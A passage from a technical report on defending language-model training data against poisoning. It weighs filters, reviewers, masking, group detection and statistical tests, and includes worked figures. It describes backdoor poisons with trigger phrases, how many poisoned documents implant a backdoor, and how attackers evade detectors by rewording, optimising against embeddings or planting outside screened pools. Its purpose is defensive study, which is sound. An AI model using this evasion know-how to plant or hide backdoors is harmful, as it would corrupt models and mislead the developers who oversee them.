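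They therefore chose to use only the small model. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so this removed a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on the tests of useful abilities. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the harmful material they wanted to remove.

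The failure of the two-step filter shows that a high score on synthetic documents can be a poor reason to trust a reviewer. A developer could make the same mistake by testing a second model only on poisons and clean pages that another model wrote. A second step may still work, since one seemed to protect general knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*.

### The cost of running a second model

A small model can review documents with little computing time. Idahl and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model took 10.3 hours on a single H100, a common AI chip, to label a million documents for 18 properties, such as quality and subject. A person spending one minute on each document would need about 16,700 hours.

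At that speed, labelling all one billion documents would take about 10,300 chip-hours, which is practical for a large developer. Idahl and colleagues labelled about 500 million documents in 3.5 hours on 3,936 older A100 chips.

Smaller models need even less compute. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label 23.6 billion documents by subject, type and quality. The job took about a week on 512 AMD MI300X chips. That is about 90,000 chip-hours, or 3.8 per million documents.

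These models were not used to detect poisons, and detecting subtle ones might require a much larger model. But a developer could run a model hundreds of times more expensive on the million flagged documents for less than human review would cost. Errors are therefore a more serious obstacle than computing cost.

### Holding documents out or giving them less weight

A developer can hold flagged documents out of training until someone has checked them. Poisoned documents cannot affect a model while they are held out, and legitimate ones can return in a later training run. If training starts before the check, that run loses the legitimate documents just as if they had been deleted. At about a minute per document, twenty people working 40 hours a week would need 21 weeks to read the million flagged documents.

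Another option is to keep flagged documents but give them less weight. The developer can scale down the training updates from them or include only a random fraction of them. At a weight of 0.1, each false positive removes the equivalent of nine tenths of a clean document from training. The 900 flagged poisoned documents would have roughly the effect of 90, and the 100 that the detector missed would bring the total to about 190. That is between the 100 documents that failed to implant the gibberish backdoor and the 250 that succeeded.

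This estimate assumes that ten poisoned documents at a tenth of the weight have the same effect as one at full weight, which nobody appears to have tested with backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents worked better when they appeared in separate training steps. Many weak exposures could therefore do more harm than estimated.

Even if the assumption holds, a partial weight is often no better than a clear choice. With V, H and q as before (the value of a legitimate document, the harm from a poison and the probability that the document is a poison), the expected cost of using weight w is

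cost = (1 − q) × (1 − w) × V + q × w × H

The expected loss is linear in the document's weight w, so it is always minimized by either deleting the document or keeping it at full weight. A partial weight makes sense only if the harm is not proportional to w, for example because the backdoor fails below some number of poisoned documents and a weight of 0.1 brings their effective number below that threshold.

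Developers can also put a special marker before doubtful text, so the model learns to associate the two. A false positive then does very little harm. Chen and colleagues point out that the model still learns the unwanted content and that users might be able to extract it. A backdoor might likewise still work when its trigger appears without the marker.

### Masking or rewriting suspicious passages

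Masking applies to only part of a document. Rathi and Radford compared two forms of it in their medical experiments. In loss masking, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so they never reach the model.

Both methods reduced medical knowledge as much as deleting whole documents did, with less damage to biology knowledge. For the largest models, removal was by far the most effective. A model trained on unfiltered data needed 7,000 times less computation to match the performance on medical text of a model trained with removal, compared with about 30 times less for whole-document filtering.

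The effect of masking on a backdoor depends on which part of the poison the developer masks. If the poison pairs a trigger with gibberish, loss masking on the gibberish stops the model from learning to produce it, even though the trigger stays in the text. Loss masking on the trigger alone doesn't prevent this, because the trigger is still in the context and the model still learns to produce what follows it. Replacing the trigger with a placeholder breaks the link between the trigger and the gibberish, though the model might learn to write gibberish after the placeholder instead. These are predictions from how training works, because Rathi and Radford did not test backdoors.

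When a detector masks passages instead of deleting documents, a false positive removes only the masked passage. Masking is especially useful for comments planted on legitimate pages. But searching for passages instead of documents lowers the base rate. If each document had five passages and each poison occupied one, the corpus would contain 1,000 poisoned passages among 5 billion, or one in 5 million. Checking passages only within documents that the detector has already flagged avoids most of this problem.

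Rewriting a flagged document keeps its subject but loses its wording. If the document was flagged by mistake, rewriting can turn a dialect into standard English or introduce errors into a rare language. At the survival rates in Graf's rewriting test, about 11 of the 900 flagged poisons would still work after rewriting if they were gibberish, compared with about 590 if they were plain false claims.

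### Comparing deletion, review and holding out

The table compares the main choices for the detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The assumptions are that reviewers spend a minute on each document, recognise 70% of the poisoned documents they read and mistake 1% of the legitimate ones for poisoned.

| What the developer does | Legitimate documents lost | Poisons that reach the model | Work |
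|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletes every flagged document | 1 million | 100 | None |
| Has people read every flag | 10,000 | 370 | 16,700 hours |
| Has people read 60,000 flags at random and keeps the unread documents | 600 | 962 | 1,000 hours |
| Holds out every flagged document and releases those that people clear from a random 60,000 | 941,000 in this run | 116 | 1,000 hours |
| Uses a second model with independent mistakes | 1,000 | 190 | About 10 chip-hours |
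| Uses a second model that confirms 5% of false flags | 50,000 | 190 | About 10 chip-hours |

The two options that take 1,000 hours differ only in what happens to flagged documents that nobody has read. Keeping these documents in the training data makes the screen almost useless, while holding them out leaves nearly as few poisoned documents as deleting everything flagged. Perfect reviewers would barely change this, because they would still read only 6% of the flagged documents.

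For a developer with plenty of other text, withholding every flagged document from training is therefore a sensible default. Reviewers can then spend their limited time on documents that would be hard to replace, such as those in a group whose flags exceed its cap. In the language with 2,000 documents, half of them wrongly flagged, a speaker could read all 1,000 flagged documents in about 17 hours.

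## Narrowing the search or judging documents in groups

Before reviewing any flags, a developer can make them more likely to be correct by screening only the part of the corpus where poisons are likely to be, or by judging related documents together. Both methods can use the same document-level detector, but they depend on guesses about the attacker.

### Screening a smaller pool

Suppose poisons could enter only through pages with public comments, which made up 3.4% of the crawled pages Graf and colleagues sampled. At the same share, the 1,000 poisons in the running example would be among 34 million documents instead of a billion, making them 29 times more prevalent. The table shows the effect for a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

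| | Whole corpus | Comment pages only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevalence | 1 in a million | 1 in 34,000 |
| False flags | 1 million | 34,000 |
| Precision | 0.09% | 2.6% |
| Hours to read every flag, at a minute each | 16,700 | 580 |
| False-positive rate needed for 50% precision | 9 in 10 million | 26 in a million |

Narrowing the pool has the same effect as adding a detector that flags every poisoned document and only 3.4% of legitimate ones. Such a detector has a likelihood ratio of 29, about as high as that of the best text filter in Furukawa and Oprea's tests.

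The two ratios multiply only if the detector works equally well inside the pool. Comment sections contain slang, spam and text in mixed languages, so the detector may make more mistakes there. If its false-positive rate on comment pages were 0.3%, it would raise 102,000 false flags, and narrowing the search would reduce false flags tenfold instead of 29-fold.

A pool can cover several routes if each adds few documents. Wikipedia, which an attacker can edit just before a snapshot, makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the data collection behind *Olmo 3*. At that share, Wikipedia would account for 670,000 documents in the running example, and adding them would enlarge the comment pool by 2%. Pages that an attacker publishes on an ordinary website are much harder to cover, because they could be almost anywhere.

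### Poisons outside the pool

Poisons outside the pool go straight into training:

overall recall = share of poisons inside the pool × detector's recall there

If only 60% of the poisons were on comment pages, the detector would catch 540 and 460 would reach the model, more than the 250 that implanted Souly's gibberish backdoor. A developer could not easily tell this from the flagged documents. Precision would be 1.6% instead of 2.6%, but a developer who does not know the number of poisons would have no reason to expect 2.6%.

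Hostile pages also get into training data by other routes. The maze page that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb came from a site set up to trap crawlers, so it would probably not have been in a pool of comment pages. Of the 36 maze pages that Common Crawl had captured in the two crawls they searched, only this one survived FineWeb's filters.

An attacker who knows which documents the developer screens can put poisoned ones elsewhere. If the developer screens only comment pages, the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents outside them, compared with 2,500 when the detector screens the whole corpus.

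A safer approach is to screen everything but use a lower threshold where poisons seem more likely. Suppose the developer believes 90% of poisons are on comment pages, and that missing a poison does as much harm as losing 1,000 legitimate documents. By the break-even rule, the developer should remove a document on a comment page if its likelihood ratio is above 38, and any other document if its ratio is above about 9,700. The next table applies these thresholds to the detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99.

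| Thresholds | Where the poisons are | Poisons caught | Legitimate documents deleted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One for the whole corpus | Anywhere | 325 | 90,000 |
| Two | 90% on comment pages | 650 | 106,000 |
| Two | None on comment pages | 130 | 106,000 |

If the developer is right, the detector catches twice as many poisoned documents for only slightly more deletions. If the attacker avoids comment pages, the detector catches less than half as many as with a single threshold, but it would catch none if the developer left the other pages unscreened.

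### How evidence adds up across documents

An attacker has to plant many documents, and they may share a website, a trigger phrase or a template. A developer can therefore ask whether a whole group looks suspicious. Suppose every document in a group of k is a poison or every one is legitimate, and the detector's errors are independent. If it flags all of them, their likelihood ratios multiply:

group likelihood ratio = (recall / false-positive rate)^k

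If a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag on one document has a likelihood ratio of 90. The combined ratio is 8,100 for two flagged documents in a group, 729,000 for three and about 66 million for four. Each unflagged document in the group multiplies the ratio by about 0.1. Three flags give almost the ratio of a million that a single document would need for even odds in the running example.

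Grouping documents does not by itself change the base rate. If the poisoned documents come in groups of ten, and the developer can sort the whole corpus into groups of ten, then 100 of 100 million groups are poisoned, which is still one in a million.

### Boilerplate and the number of possible groups

The errors are rarely independent, because legitimate documents also come in groups. Deduplication discarded three quarters of the documents that reached that step of the *Olmo 3* pipeline. *CMASS* (2026), which presents a test suite for search agents, lists the 20 largest groups of exact duplicates in ClimbMix, a curated pretraining corpus. Nearly all were website boilerplate or pages with improperly extracted text.

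Removing copies leaves documents that follow the same template with different details. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) used a neural network to compare news articles in C4 and found 27 groups of more than 1,000 texts each. The groups included death notices and reports on how often individual doctors prescribed certain drugs. If a detector wrongly flags one death notice, it will probably flag many of the others for the same reason, so a thousand flags may provide little more information than one.

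The developer also has to find the groups. A page can be grouped with others from the same website, with others that use the same template, and in many more ways with pages that share one of its phrases. The more groups a developer checks, the more will look suspicious by chance, which is the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, sets the threshold for each group by dividing the acceptable overall chance of a false alarm by the number of groups checked.

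A numerical example shows both effects. The detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and the 1,000 poisoned documents form 100 groups of ten. To keep the chance of flagging any legitimate group below 5%, the developer sets a minimum number of flagged documents per group, assuming that the detector's errors are independent. In half the cases that assumption is wrong, because 1% of legitimate groups follow a template and the detector flags either all ten documents in such a group or none.

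| Groups checked | Legitimate groups that follow a template | Flags required, out of 10 | Legitimate groups flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 million | None | 6 | 0.02 | nearly 100% |
| 10 billion | None | 7 | 0.01 | nearly 100% |
| 100 million | 1% | 6 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 billion | 1% | 7 | 1 million | 0.01% |

If errors are independent, checking 100 times as many groups requires raising the threshold by only one flag, and the detector still finds about 99 of the 100 poisoned groups. Templates reduce precision far more, because they produce 10,000 false groups even without the wider search, and requiring all ten flags would not remove them. With templates alone, precision is still about 100 times higher than the 0.009% the detector achieves on single documents. Combining templates with the wider search eliminates nearly all of that gain.

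The last row is pessimistic in one respect, because many of the million false groups would contain the same documents and a developer could merge them. But the assumption about templates is mild, since it implies a correlation of only 0.01 between the detector's mistakes on two documents in the same group.

Larger groups could make up for a much weaker detector. Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand (2011), in *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network*, studied a network of sensors in which one cluster gives slightly raised readings. Their test adds up the readings in each possible cluster and divides by the square root of its size. For compact clusters in space, it works in a large network of m sensors if

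average rise × √(cluster size) > √(2 × ln(m / cluster size))

where the rise is in standard deviations. If 1,000 poisons sat together among a billion documents, the right-hand side would be 5.3, so the average rise would have to exceed only 0.17. A detector with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, could manage that. Screening documents one at a time takes a separation of about 6.

The formula is only a rough guide for documents, which have no fixed positions in space, and it assumes independent readings. A correlation of 0.01 between readings within a cluster would more than triple the random variation in the total for 1,000 documents and raise the required separation to about 0.55.

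### CleanBase

The method in *CleanBase*, published in May 2026, treats similarity itself as the sign of an attack. It screens the databases that chatbots search for answers. An attacker who wants a chatbot to give a false answer to one question often plants several documents about that question, and these tend to resemble one another. The method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
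2. The program links each document to the ten most similar ones.
3. It keeps only links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average link.
4. It flags every document in a clique, a set of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

The researchers tested it on six databases and nine attacks. The false-positive rate averaged just under 2%. The share of malicious documents it missed ranged from zero for the simplest attack to 34% for an attack that tailored each document to the chatbot's search system.

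One database contained 500 malicious documents among 2.68 million legitimate ones, a prevalence of about 1 in 5,400. Against an attack that used no knowledge of the search system, CleanBase caught 452 of the malicious documents and falsely flagged about 48,000 legitimate ones, for a precision of about 0.9%. Its likelihood ratio was 50. Even odds in the running example would require a ratio 20,000 times as large.

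Grouping helped most when individual documents showed few signs of poisoning. DataSentinel, a detector that reads one document at a time, caught 1.6% of the documents in that attack across the six databases. Its false-positive rate was 0.4%, so the ratio of its detection rate to its false-positive rate was about 4. For an attack whose documents contained explicit commands to ignore the chatbot's instructions, DataSentinel caught 81%, a ratio of about 200, compared with about 50 for CleanBase.

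The false-positive rate was 0.1% in the smallest database (5,183 documents) and 3.4% to 4.0% in the two with more than 5 million. Differences in subject may explain some of this gap, but size probably matters too, because a document in a larger collection is more likely to have close neighbours. If the similarity threshold stays fixed, one term in the study's theoretical limit on the false-positive rate grows roughly as the tenth power of the number of documents. Without the step that removes weaker links, the method flagged more than 99% of legitimate documents.

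An attacker can also make the documents less alike. Having a language model reword them raised the average share missed from 6% to 20%. An attacker who knew the detector's embedding model and optimised the documents against it raised the share to 96%. Two documents per question are too few to form a clique, so the method finds nothing. But these changes usually made the attacks less effective. On a finance database, going from five documents per question to two cut one attack's success rate from 42% to 29%.

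That trade-off may be much weaker in pretraining. A poisoned document in a retrieval database has to resemble the question to be retrieved, so the attacker's documents tend to resemble one another. A pretraining poison only has to repeat an association. Souly's gibberish poisons, for example, had little in common except the trigger. Filtering out near-duplicates before training would also remove some of the most similar poisons, and the rest would be harder for a group detector to match.

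Even poisoned documents that argue for the same view need not be unusually alike. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026), a study of slanted documents in retrieval databases, compared 588 planted documents with 1,478 written by people. The typical planted document had a similarity of 0.798 to its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.772 for the typical human-written one. No planted document was a near-duplicate of another.

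A shared phrase is a more promising way to link backdoor poisons, since they need a trigger. TRACE also searches for recurring phrases, but only among the few documents returned for one question. In a pretraining corpus, a developer would have to check every phrase that recurs anywhere.

### Establishing that poison is present

A developer may be able to tell that a corpus contains poisoned documents without being able to identify them. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the basic idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey called this second look at the tests as a whole "higher criticism".

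Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned the idea into a general test. For a corpus, it would work as follows:

1. Give each of the N documents a p-value, the chance that a legitimate document would score at least as high.
2. Choose a cutoff α and find the share of p-values at or below it. Without poisons, this share should be close to α.
3. Divide the excess by its standard deviation:

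   HC(α) = √N × (share at or below α − α) / √(α × (1 − α))

4. Repeat for many cutoffs and take the largest result. A high value means that there are too many high scores for chance to explain.

They analysed the test with a sparse mixture, in which most scores follow a normal distribution and a small share ε follow the same curve shifted upwards by μ standard deviations. They describe rarity with an exponent β, defined by ε = N^(−β). In the running example, N is 10⁹ and ε is 10⁻⁶, so β is 2/3. For β between 1/2 and 3/4, the boundary between what a test can and cannot detect is

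μ = √(2 × (β − 1/2) × ln N)

which gives 2.63 here. As N grows, any test fails below the boundary, and higher criticism succeeds above it without the developer having to know μ or ε. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the share of false discoveries, would need a μ of 2.72, so higher criticism has only a slight advantage at this rarity. Catching 90% of the poisons at 50% precision takes a separation of 6.06.

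The boundary is too optimistic for a real corpus, because it describes what happens as N grows without limit. Donoho and Jin warn that the sample size needed near the boundary can be enormous, and even a billion documents are too few. The next table uses a cutoff that one legitimate document in 50 million passes. Without poisons, about 20 documents in a billion would pass, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

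| Detector's AUROC | Separation (μ) | Extra documents that pass because of 1,000 poisons | Excess in standard deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.98 | 2.90 | 5 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 14 | 3.1 |
| 0.999 | 4.37 | 131 | 29 |

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) used simulations to find how large the result must be to count as significant. For 125,000 tests, a version that ignores the very smallest p-values had to exceed 3.3 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 4.0 for 1%. These values rise very slowly with the number of tests, so the detector with an AUROC of 0.99 is a borderline case. The detector with an AUROC of 0.999 clearly shows that something is wrong, but 869 of the 1,000 poisoned documents score below the cutoff.

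### What can imitate an attack

The test relies on knowing how legitimate documents score. Accurately measuring a rate of one in 50 million would require a calibration set of hundreds of millions of legitimate documents. Donoho and Jin describe a similar difficulty in genetics, where even the scores of genes with no effect often do not follow the distribution predicted by theory.

Lookalikes are the greater problem. The 10,000 in the earlier example would produce a large excess even in a corpus with no poisons. Comparing the corpus with an older crawl could cancel out the lookalikes that both contain. But if garbled PDFs were the lookalikes and became 10% more common between the two crawls, the extra 1,000 would look the same as an attack.

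Related documents can also distort the result. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) uses higher criticism to test whether someone has edited a few sentences of a machine-written text, without knowing which ones. According to the paper, the test is fairly robust when neighbouring sentences are related. But web templates can link thousands of pages across a crawl, which is a much stronger dependence.

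### Acting on a result that names no document

The developer can repeat the test on parts of the corpus, such as individual crawls or groups of websites. Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.99 and all 1,000 poisons are in one of 100 equal parts. At a cutoff of 3.4 in a million, about 34 documents in that part should pass by chance, but about 147 do. The excess is 19 standard deviations, compared with 3 for the whole corpus, and remains clearly significant after correcting for testing 100 parts. If the poisons were spread evenly, each part would hold ten and none would stand out.

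Once the excess points to one part of the corpus, the developer has a smaller pool to search, with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. A developer with plenty of other text could also leave out all 10 million documents in that part, or 1% of the corpus, without identifying the poisoned ones. Arias-Castro and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for sensor networks, in which a system that uses few resources checks for signs of a cluster and one that uses more then locates it.

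If the model has already been trained, a positive result is a reason to examine it more closely. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and tried to recover the triggers. Their simplest method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into test prompts one at a time and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, while three methods that searched for the trigger from scratch never found it. A real developer would not know which trigger to include, but could test phrases that are unusually common in the highest-scoring documents.

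The researchers also knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt the trigger belonged. No method exposed every backdoor, but some of the models had become easy to manipulate with many different inputs. Hughes and colleagues consider this a useful warning sign even when the trigger remains unknown.

Finding the trigger would largely solve the problem of identifying the poisoned documents, because a text search could then find every document that contains it. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes a method that does not need a fixed phrase. It first looks for test examples on which a few training examples had an abnormally large influence, then uses those influences to identify the planted examples. In some tests it found every planted example with no false positives. But the attacks in those tests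 made a model mislabel particular examples, and estimating the influence of a billion documents on a large language model would take far more computation.
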